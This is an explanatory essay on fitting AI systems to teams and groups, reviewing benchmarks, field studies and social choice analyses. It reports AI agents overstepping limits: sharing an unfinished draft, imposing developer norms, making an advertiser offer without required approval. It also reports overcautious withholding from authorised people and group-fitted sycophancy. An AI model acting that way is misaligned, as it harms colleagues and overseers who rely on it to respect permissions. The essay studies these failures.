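Contact may also increase at first and decline later. In *AI-human learning systems* (2025), Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis simulated how a team's individual knowledge, its shared knowledge and the AI's knowledge changed over five years. With typical settings, productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level, began to fall after six months and was three times the starting level three years later, according to McCombs School of Business' *AI: Not Always a Team Player*. AI helped each member concentrate on a speciality, so members talked less about the joint task. After five weeks, the team was forgetting shared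 knowledge faster than it was building it.

Nobody has observed a real team going through this decline, but the simulation is a reason to be careful with short trials. The simulated team's productivity kept rising for months after its shared knowledge had begun to shrink, so a three-month study would have found only benefits. However, Büchsenschuss and colleagues found more contact between employees at a stage when members of the simulated team were already losing touch. Mapping the same networks again after a year or two would show whether the gain lasted.

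Some worries are about tools that few companies use yet. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 23 managers and workers imagined managers using AI doubles to attend meetings and answer staff. Participants feared less informal contact and a weaker sense of belonging. These fears suggest what people would miss if managers used such tools, but they are poor evidence of what the tools would do.

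### One agent for a whole team

Companies now sell AI agents that join a team's chat and take requests from everyone in it. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied such an agent at Google in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*. Over five months, more than 20 teams gave it access to their chats, documents and lists of software bugs. Each team had its own copy, with its own memory and optional instructions, and the agent could act without being asked.

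The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. They deliberately included people who liked the agent and people who didn't, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often it does.

The agent was fairly good at etiquette that it could infer from the number and timing of messages. When two people were dominating a 1,500-person channel, it suggested that they move to a separate thread, and one interviewee approved. It also found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the design. But it often misread rules that nobody had written down:

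- An employee mentioned that a poster was coming along well, and the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft.
- It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, as though she or he would be fixing them.
- It took a lively discussion for a conflict and offered to arrange a meeting. As another interviewee pointed out, somebody then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them wanted.
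- It treated differences between successive versions of documents as errors, and its comments cost developers part of a morning.

In the case of the poster, the agent had permission to open the file. A colleague with the same access would probably have known that this didn't make it all right to share the draft.

Some people also began to behave differently towards their teammates. The developers had designed the agent to coach people on how they communicate, and it privately messaged one employee about the tone of a sarcastic joke. Another interviewee felt they had to "be super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. One thought the team might be using its chat less, and others moved sensitive conversations to places where the agent couldn't read them.

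One interviewee described a "bystander effect". When somebody asks for help in the chat and the agent replies, colleagues assume the problem is being handled, even if the reply was useless. A norm of helping can weaken this way even if colleagues still think they ought to help, because they no longer realise that anybody needs it. If requests go unanswered often enough, people may stop making them. This is based on a single account, but a team could check it by comparing how often members answered each other before and after the team started using the agent.

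Serving a whole team therefore didn't align the agent with that team's norms. Its cheerful manner and its idea of healthy communication came from its developers. Some teams welcomed both, and one named the agent and thought of it as a teammate. A manager also saw value in an agent that would object to a manager's bad behaviour when nobody else dared to. Such an agent might strengthen a norm that people were too junior to enforce, but when it objects to harmless sarcasm, it imposes a norm the team doesn't have.

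### Serving several people who disagree

A shared assistant also has to decide what to do when its users want different things. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat each user as a separate principal. The assistant should choose the action *a* that gives the highest value of

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

from among the actions that the organisation's rules allow. Each U measures how well the action serves one user, given that person's private information and level of authority. Each w is the weight that the user receives, which someone outside the system sets.

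The rules come in two kinds. Under the authority rule, the assistant may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone more senior. Under the access rule, it may reveal private information only to people with permission to see it.

Suppose a manager asks a shared assistant to announce a product on Friday, two engineers ask it to wait until Monday, and the assistant gives each person's request equal weight.

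| Announcement | Value to the manager | Value to each engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Monday | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Monday has the higher total, but the authority rule excludes it, so the assistant announces the product on Friday. If all three people had the same rank, it would choose Monday. The team might also have a custom that nothing launches until the engineers are happy with it. The formula could include this custom as another rule, or as part of what each person wants, but only if somebody added it.

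Yang and colleagues' test suite, Muses-Bench, fixes the weights and rules beforehand and checks how well models follow them. (Developers also have their own policies on whose instructions prevail, which the suite doesn't examine.) It contains three tests:

1. **Conflicting instructions.** For example, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue. The model must select the requests it should follow and then carry them out.
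2. **Access control.** The model guards information such as salaries. It must answer people who are entitled to the information and refuse everybody else, including people who falsely claim to have permission.
3. **Meetings.** The model must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend, and ask for any information it lacks.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. The table gives the scores, out of 100, of four of the strongest.

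| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised people | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything it shouldn't, partly because it also withheld information from people entitled to it. Models were less reliable when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for carrying out instructions fell from 94.2 when requests were compatible to 86.8 when they conflicted. Models also protected information less well in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's score for this fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Even the best model failed to arrange a fifth of the meetings.

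An assistant scores well on the first test mostly by respecting rank. That would be wrong in an operating theatre where the group's norm is that any nurse may stop a procedure, regardless of seniority. Yang and colleagues say that their fixed hierarchy is only a setting for the tests, and warn that a system that relies on seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power. The people in the tests are invented, so the results can't show how real colleagues would react to an assistant that always sided with the boss.

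### Knowing when to hold back

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out for themselves what an organisation expects. An agent spends a simulated working day in a job with colleagues who are also language models and have their own goals and authority. The 100 tasks are technically easy, but it is hard to know what the agent may decide, promise or share.

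In one task, an AI agent acts as the programming director at a television station when a network broadcast displaces a local show. A model called Astra 6.2 updated the listings and informed the right people. But in two of its three attempts, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed in writing. The advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, required that agreement. In one of those attempts, the agent later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

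Astra 6.2, the best of the 11 models, solved 84% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 50% in all three. On average, the models passed 92.8% of the checks that were technically difficult and 69.7% of those that were difficult because of other people. Within the second group, they passed 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness. With more reasoning, the models failed to do something they should have done 30% less often, but did something they shouldn't have done only 10% less often.

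Better models alone may not fix this. Models' scores on a general capability index correlated strongly with their results on most checks (0.87), but only weakly with whether they kept confidences (0.30).

People found discretion hard too. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average model outperformed them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. The tasks were harder than a typical day's work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. An agent might be as discreet as the colleague it replaces and still do more damage if it handles much more confidential information in a day.

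### Measuring an organisation's values

After a year with AI, a firm's employees who had taken pride in admitting mistakes early might write better proposals, know more of their colleagues and share an assistant that never reveals salaries, but be slower to admit their mistakes. None of the measures in these studies would detect this slowness.

Bicchieri's definition of a norm suggests that researchers could ask employees whether they report their own mistakes, whether they think their colleagues do, and whether they think those colleagues would think less of them for hiding one. Researchers would have to survey teams with and without AI, both before and after it was introduced. Records would also help, such as the time between an error and the first report of it. A company's published list of values can't replace this evidence, because practice can change without anyone rewriting the list.

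Such a study would still not show whether individual alignment was the cause. Researchers would need to compare teams whose assistants are fitted to each member with teams whose assistant is fitted to the team as a whole.

In June 2026, De Stefano and Oseguera registered a trial, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (2026), to compare how people consult colleagues with and without AI. They planned to hire 330 freelancers through the website Upwork, with 110 working alone and 220 in pairs, and to give AI to half of each group. Everyone could consult a supervisor who had information about the firm. The researchers would record how often people consulted their partner or supervisor, at what stage of the work, and what they discussed. They planned to run the experiment from July to November 2026.

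This would show directly whether people with AI ask each other for help less often, which Anthropic's staff could only describe from memory. The records also separate coaching and requests for help from routine exchanges of information, so they could show a drop in either that a count of messages would miss.

The trial also varies what people gain from working together. Some pairs earn a bonus based on experts' ratings of their work, and others earn one based on each partner's opinion of the other. If AI reduces consultation only among pairs whose bonus depends on the experts, that would suggest that people stop consulting each other when they no longer gain from it, and that employers could restore the habit by rewarding it. If consultation falls equally in both groups, rewarding people for being good partners is probably not enough to keep them consulting each other.

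But freelancers hired for one job have no shared customs to lose, and a pair is too small to show how one person's withdrawal spreads through a team. With 55 pairs in each group, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.40 standard deviations or more. It could easily miss a drop half that size, which might be enough to change what colleagues expect of one another if it were repeated every week in a real company.

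## How can a group's values be made a target for an AI system?

To fit an assistant to a group, developers need a description of the group's values that they can train a model on and test it against. Researchers have used at least five kinds of target: the group's most common answer, its spread of answers, principles its members agree on, the behaviour they reward and punish, and numerical weights on named values. The choice of target can change what the assistant does, even for the same group.

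### Five targets for one divided team

Suppose ten engineers share an assistant that delivers their comments on each other's designs. Six want it to post the comments in the team's channel, where everybody can learn from them, and four want it to send the comments privately to the design's author.

| Target | Data it needs | How researchers can score it | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|---|
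| Most common answer | Members' answers to a set of questions | How often the model picks the answer most members gave | Posts every comment publicly |
| Spread of answers | Answers from enough members to estimate each answer's share | How close the model's predicted shares are to the real ones | Posts 60% of comments publicly and 40% privately, at random |
| Agreed principles | Proposed statements and members' votes on them | Whether the model's behaviour follows the text | Shows the author a comment first, if the team has agreed on that |
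| Rewarded and punished behaviour | Votes, thanks, complaints and removed posts | How well the model predicts what members will approve of | Posts publicly but cuts out mockery, if mockery is what draws complaints |
| Weights on named values | Choices between options, and judgements of how well each option serves each value | How many of the members' choices the weights reproduce | Picks the option with the highest weighted score |

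The most common answer suits 60% of the team. If the assistant instead gives each answer as often as team members prefer it, each of the six gets her preferred answer 60% of the time and each of the four 40% of the time. The average across the team is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Drawing answers at random in this way does worse on this measure than following the majority whenever one side is larger, but the minority sometimes gets the answer it prefers. The spread of answers is probably more useful when a newcomer asks what the team thinks, because the assistant can tell her that opinion is divided.

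If each assistant were perfectly aligned to its engineer's preferences, all ten engineers could send comments the way they like, but the team would have no common rule. An engineer who prefers privacy would still find criticism of her design in the channel whenever the reviewer was one of the six who prefer to post there.

Norms and values also work differently as targets. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) models norms as conditions that an action either meets or breaks, and values as objectives that it can serve to a greater or lesser degree. An assistant could therefore apply a norm against mocking the author to rule out some comments, then use the team's values to choose among the rest.

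Weights can favour an option that nobody has voted on. Suppose posting publicly scores 1 for openness and 0 for tact, a private message scores 0 and 1, and showing the author a comment a day before posting it scores 0.7 and 0.8. The six engineers give openness a weight of 0.7 and tact 0.3, while the other four do the reverse. With the six engineers' weights, the delay totals 0.73 and posting at once totals 0.7. With the other four's weights, the delay totals 0.77 and a private message totals 0.7, so all ten prefer the delay. This result depends on the scores. If the delay scored only 0.6 for openness, the six would go back to posting at once.

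### Learning weights from people's choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning such weights. The method first learns a "grounding", a set of functions shared by everyone that score each option on each named value. It then sorts people into groups and gives each group its own weights, which add up to 1.

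It scores the result in three ways:

- **Coherence:** how often the grounding agrees with people's judgements about which option serves a value better.
- **Representativeness:** the share of each person's choices that her group's weights reproduce, averaged over everyone.
- **Conciseness:** how often the two most similar groups would choose differently. This discourages the method from creating groups that hardly differ.

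The researchers tested the method on 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The named values were saving time, saving money and comfort. One set of weights on these values reproduced 80.7% of choices, and three sets reproduced 84.5%. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group, although the method had no information about why people were travelling.

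An ordinary reward model without named values reproduced 96.4% of choices, but its internal scores did not match the meanings of time, cost and comfort. A group that wants to inspect and debate its target may accept the lower accuracy of a model with named values, because its members can more easily debate how much weight comfort deserves than the inside of a neural network.

The labels need some caution too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose the three values themselves and used the routes' features to decide what served each one. They left comfort undefined when one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so nothing constrained the model's comfort scores in those cases. They suggest this may be why the single set of weights relied entirely on comfort. The travellers were also strangers, and having similar priorities doesn't make them a group with shared norms.

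### Can models work out what a community prefers?

Online votes provide a large record of what members reward. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, used them to build 12,149 test questions from 6,919 subreddits, the separate forums that make up Reddit. For most tasks, a model receives a profile of the community, which GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments, and then does one of the following:

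1. **Preference identification:** pick the reply the community liked best, usually from about four.
2. **Preference distribution:** predict how the community's approval was divided among the replies.
3. **Community-consistent generation:** write a reply that suits the community. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o, which is itself one of the models tested, compare the replies in pairs. This gives each model a rating like a chess player's.
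4. **Community identification:** work out which community produced a given pattern of votes.

The table shows results for four of the 17 models. An order score of 1 means the model ranked the replies exactly as the community did, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. A distance of 0 means the model predicted the shares perfectly.

| Model | Picked the preferred reply | Order of replies | Distance from real shares | Identified the community | Writing rating |
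|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.147 | 0.136 | 82.3% | 206 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.141 | 0.131 | 84.3% | 256 |
| Grok 4 | 37.3% | 0.168 | 0.114 | 82.2% | 479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.009 | 0.113 | 29.2% | 812 |

The models chose among four replies, so guessing would score 25%, and even the best model picked the community's favourite only somewhat more often than that. Newer models may do better, but size alone helped little. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 scored 35.3%, and the largest, with about ten times as many parameters, scored 36.8%.

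The models seem much better at identifying communities, but mostly because they recognise the topic. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy on this task without the votes. One score also isn't enough to judge a model. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the real shares, but its ranking of the replies was almost unrelated to the community's, which could happen if it predicted fairly even shares for every reply.

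Models did worse on small communities, which are most likely to have norms that outsiders don't know. They did better with the original conversations than with a summary, so a small group might get better results by supplying more of its own records.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of a community's norms. People upvote a reply because it is funny or because they saw it early, and a reply can be unpopular without breaking any rule. Lin and Wei suggest adding moderators' records, which would show what a community punishes. Even then, developers would need to ask members what they expect of each other, since Bicchieri's definition of a norm depends on those expectations.

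### What happens when a model learns a group's typical answers

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used three methods to adapt four small open models to 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. In the first, they told the model which group its user belonged to. In the second, they trained it on replies arguing for the group's most common answers to survey questions. In the third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), they trained it to favour those replies over replies arguing for other answers.

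The researchers then measured how often each model favoured its group's most common answer to about 265 new questions. Averaged over all models and groups, the rate was 39.8% before any fitting, 40.9% with the label alone, 44.7% with the second method and 47.1% with DPO. The models also learned differences between the groups. On questions where groups disagreed, DPO models chose their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and another group's 28.0%.

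But groups gained unequally from the same amount of training.

| Group | Before | After DPO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |

People who had never married also gained more than married people and those living with a partner. Differences by education and income were too small to be sure of. Zhao and colleagues point out that unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, since some groups may answer less consistently or hold opinions further from the model's initial answers. A company that reported only the average gain would still hide that its product served some customers much better than others.

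Training also changed how the models treated users in situations unrelated to the survey. The researchers measured sycophancy in seven ways, using factual questions and r/AmITheAsshole posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Models fitted to Democrats affirmed these posters more than before, and models fitted to Republicans affirmed them less. But the Democratic models were also less accepting of the posters' accounts of events and less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. Averaging the seven measures would hide at least half of the change, because increases and decreases cancel out.

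One author had left work for five hours to visit a grandmother in hospital, then cut short a long lunch break after a supervisor complained. A Democratic model's response defended the author and suggested that the employer might have staffing problems, while the Republican model's response stressed workplace policies. For both models, the closest training example was a survey question about reducing work hours for family, and the two groups' most common answers to it differed.

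This may not be sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has learned a group's views on family and work will judge quarrels about them differently, even if it is no more sycophantic. A group might want that, but the models learned from opinion surveys, and nobody asked the groups how an assistant should advise people in a quarrel. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

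### What a group label misses

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses 959 Americans' answers to a 57-item questionnaire that measures how much a person prioritises each of 19 values, such as caring for others, tradition and achievement. The researchers selected 152 very different profiles and asked a small Llama model for advice on dilemmas in which values conflict. Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values. The table shows how closely the ranking of values by these ratings matched their ranking in the person's profile, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

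| What the model had | Match with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 |
| Only the values most relevant to the question | 0.372 |
| The relevant values, plus training on those values | 0.522 |

Demographic facts therefore added almost nothing, consistent with the tiny gain from a label in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Two women of the same age, party and ethnicity can disagree about whether loyalty matters more than ambition.

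It is less certain how much value profiles improve replies. When people rated how strongly some of the replies expressed the relevant values, naming those values in the prompt raised the average rating only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. An AI judge also rated the model's reasoning as less sound when the best method was used, although human readers saw a smaller decline. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice fitted to a person's values may be more persuasive to them, and say that companies should get the person's consent before building such a profile.

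These results count against using demographic categories as group targets, but we can infer much less from them about teams or forums. People don't usually expect anything of each other because they share an income bracket. Members of a research team do have expectations of each other, and their customs may predict what they want from a shared assistant even if their personal values differ. None of these studies compared the two kinds of group.

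### Principles chosen by a public vote

Developers can ask a group's members to write down their values instead of inferring them. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, lets developers use written values to train a model. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges which of two answers follows the principles better. These judgements replace human ratings in part of the training.

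In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant.

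Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the probabilities that a member of each group agrees with it:

consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants and group B contains the rest. If 90% of group A and 50% of group B support a statement, it has 77% support overall but a consensus of 0.45. A statement with 75% support in both groups has slightly less overall support but a higher consensus, 0.56. The rule therefore favours statements that both groups accept.

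*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the concern that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula reduces this problem for the two groups that Polis found, but it gives no special protection to a small minority spread across both.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, for example to people with disabilities. The two models performed equally well on language and mathematics, and people who used them saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas tested.

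The model was also 2 to 3 percentage points worse than Anthropic's at matching Americans' political opinions, across every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People with strong opinions may still want an impartial assistant, so a group's principles for an assistant can differ from its typical survey answers.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a particular principle. Researchers also made many decisions on the public's behalf. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution contained the same number of ideas as Anthropic's, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

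### Comparing a company's rules with public opinion

OpenAI started with its existing Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

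People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. However, OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopted some and postponed or rejected others. It was cautious partly because participants had judged single answers without considering wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. This is a fair objection to using their rankings as collective values, because a person may like a persuasive answer in one conversation but not want a company to send millions of them.

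The participants had less control than those in the Polis experiment. OpenAI chose the requests, focused on preferences people shared, and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. The company acknowledges these limits and says future work could produce several defaults for people with different perspectives. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

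### The Habermas Machine

Participants in both projects judged statements or answers separately, without working towards a common position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that helps small groups reach one. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under the right conditions.

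In their experiments, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each member privately writes her opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to select the best ones.
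4. Members rank the selected statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and members vote again.

The third step uses personalisation to build a target for the group. The system models each member separately and uses those models to find one statement for everybody.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, each with one member as mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had instructions and a generous bonus for success, but they were ordinary participants, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. Another experiment found that revised statements did better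 when the machine was given the criticisms, so people weren't simply favouring the later statement.

Members' opinions also moved closer together after mediated deliberation, but not when people exchanged views without a mediator. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of people on each side, so a group split 60 to 40 would score 20 percentage points. Tessler and colleagues found that bias in the AI couldn't explain the shifts. If deliberation changes what people think, the resulting target describes their views after discussion, which may be closer to what they would endorse on reflection than their answers to a quick survey.

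Support for the majority position rose, but the machine still took minority opinions into account. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the machine's first statements gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight, and its revised statements gave them more than proportional weight. However, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, notes that the machine's statements were no better than human ones at including the minority position.

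A team could use the same procedure to write principles for its assistant. Tessler and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the groups' statements, so their work doesn't show whether members would like how it behaved. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. If members only wrote to a machine, they would lose the chance to argue face to face, which may teach them what each of their colleagues will tolerate.

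### Who counts as a member?

Setting any target requires deciding whose answers to include. If two contractors join the ten engineers and both prefer private comments, the split becomes six to six, leaving no majority. The team has to decide whether contractors who will leave in a month should help set its rules.

Researchers often decide whose values to include for practical reasons. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a trial run. OpenAI required participants to read English. Zhao and colleagues left out people who leaned towards neither main party and grouped divorced, separated and widowed people together. Each choice made the study easier to run but also changed whose values the model learned.

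Sometimes the data determine the groups, as in the study of Swiss travellers, but someone still has to choose the number of groups. In that study, the method's score was best with two groups, but the researchers chose three because two groups reproduced hardly more of the travellers' choices than one group did.

### Who speaks for the group?

Members also differ in how much they contribute. On Reddit, frequent voters have more influence on a target than people who only read. In a workplace, a manager might write the principles and call them the team's. Equal votes avoid both problems, but a group may have good reasons to give some people more say. A surgical team might want its most experienced nurses to define safe practice, and a recovery forum might place more trust in people who have been through withdrawal than in newcomers.

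AI can also misrepresent members who took part. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* compares the Habermas Machine's predictions of people's preferences to casting votes on their behalf. If the reward model predicts less accurately for someone who writes in non-standard English, the effect is like giving her a confusing ballot. A fair voting rule can't fully correct this, because it counts inaccurately predicted preferences. Members can reject a bad prediction when they rank the statements the machine shows them, but they can't choose drafts that it leaves out.

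### When a group target becomes a stereotype

A majority vote can set a reasonable rule for a group even if it poorly predicts what an individual member prefers. If a team of ten engineers votes six to four to post comments publicly, all ten may accept the result. But an assistant that assumes each member likes public criticism will be wrong about four of them.

Demographic targets carry a greater risk, because the people in the category never agreed to a common rule. An assistant that notices a user is a Republican and gives her the typical Republican answer may misjudge her, and may also make her think that people like her are supposed to hold that view. Copying the group's spread of answers wouldn't solve this, because an answer drawn at random from that spread would not be based on her own views.

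Developers can reduce the problem by using a group's target only for matters the group decides together and asking the user about the rest. The engineers' assistant would then follow the team's rule when it delivers a comment, but would not assume that its user agrees with the rule.

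## Can a sum of individual preferences stand for a collective value?

When ten engineers vote on how to deliver comments, they know they are choosing one rule for everyone. People who rate a language model's answers are not voting on a shared rule, but training still combines their conflicting choices into a single set of scores. Researchers can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, to identify which voting rule this training resembles and what that rule leaves out.

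### What pooled training computes

Suppose five users rank three answers to the same question. Three rank A first, B second and C third. The other two rank B first, C second and A third. Raters compare every pair equally often.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | To B | To C | Average | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 2 |

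In the last column, an answer gets two points for each user who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. This is the Borda count, which always ranks answers in the same order as their average share of wins. A reward model trained on these comparisons would score B highest, even though most users prefer A to B and most prefer A to C.

This happens because training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its comparisons, equals its actual one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards have the same order as the average win rates. Here the best-fitting rewards predict that 58% of users prefer B to A, when only 40% do, because a single reward for B has to account for both its narrow loss to A and its easy win over C. As *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out,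 a formula that fits every individual's choices may not fit the choices of the whole population.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved the Borda result for RLHF when raters differ in ways the data don't record. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper on ranking tournament players.

B may be a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five users rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Critics reply that this rewards bland answers.

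The result's dependence on C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. A also wins if C comes up less than half as often as each of the other answers. A language model may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another, so the winner can depend on how often the model generates each answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives near-duplicates less weight, but developers must still decide which answers count as near-duplicates.

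Developers can also change which answer ranks first when they prepare the data. Many replace the raters' votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairs they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. A wins two pairs, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

The Borda result also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate all their scores from the same parameters, so fitting some comparisons well can mean fitting others badly. Researchers have proved that such a model can even score one answer below another when every rater prefers the first, though the proof doesn't show that this is common.

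### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings is free of this kind of trouble. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings and never produces a circle, in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A.
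- If everybody prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, since removing C changes the order of A and B. Majority votes on each pair meet the last three conditions but can break the first. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

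In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no way of pooling preferences is neutral between values. She accepts that the theorem's formal conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, which learns numerical scores from partly random choices, but her more modest conclusion about neutrality seems right. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about training objectives, arguing that each is a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

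The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad or that groups can't make reasonable decisions. A group might be willing to give up the third condition. A language model also doesn't have to give everyone the same answer every time. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a model to do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons with any rival model. The trained model would always give answer A in the example with five users, and would give each answer a third of the time in the example with the circle.

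Arrow's conditions also leave out how strongly people feel. If we could measure that on a common scale, we could add it up. A good argument for doing so is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, cited by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Harsanyi proved that a group's preferences between risky prospects must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences if the group's preferences meet the usual standards of rational choice and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and ratings of pairs of answers don't directly measure how much each person cares.

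### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this missing information can lower users' average utility. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Users choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, where β measures how reliably they pick the one they prefer. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

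Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and about 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer. The other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the rest. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority, whose preference is weak, chooses A 38% of the time. Overall, every answer, including A, wins half of its comparisons. A's average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08, but the pooled comparisons don't show this difference. A method that has only those comparisons must guess, and if there are many answers, it will probably miss A.

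When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Nash learning achieves this minimum. RLHF's worst case is higher, though it can't exceed the square of this number, or about 6.4.

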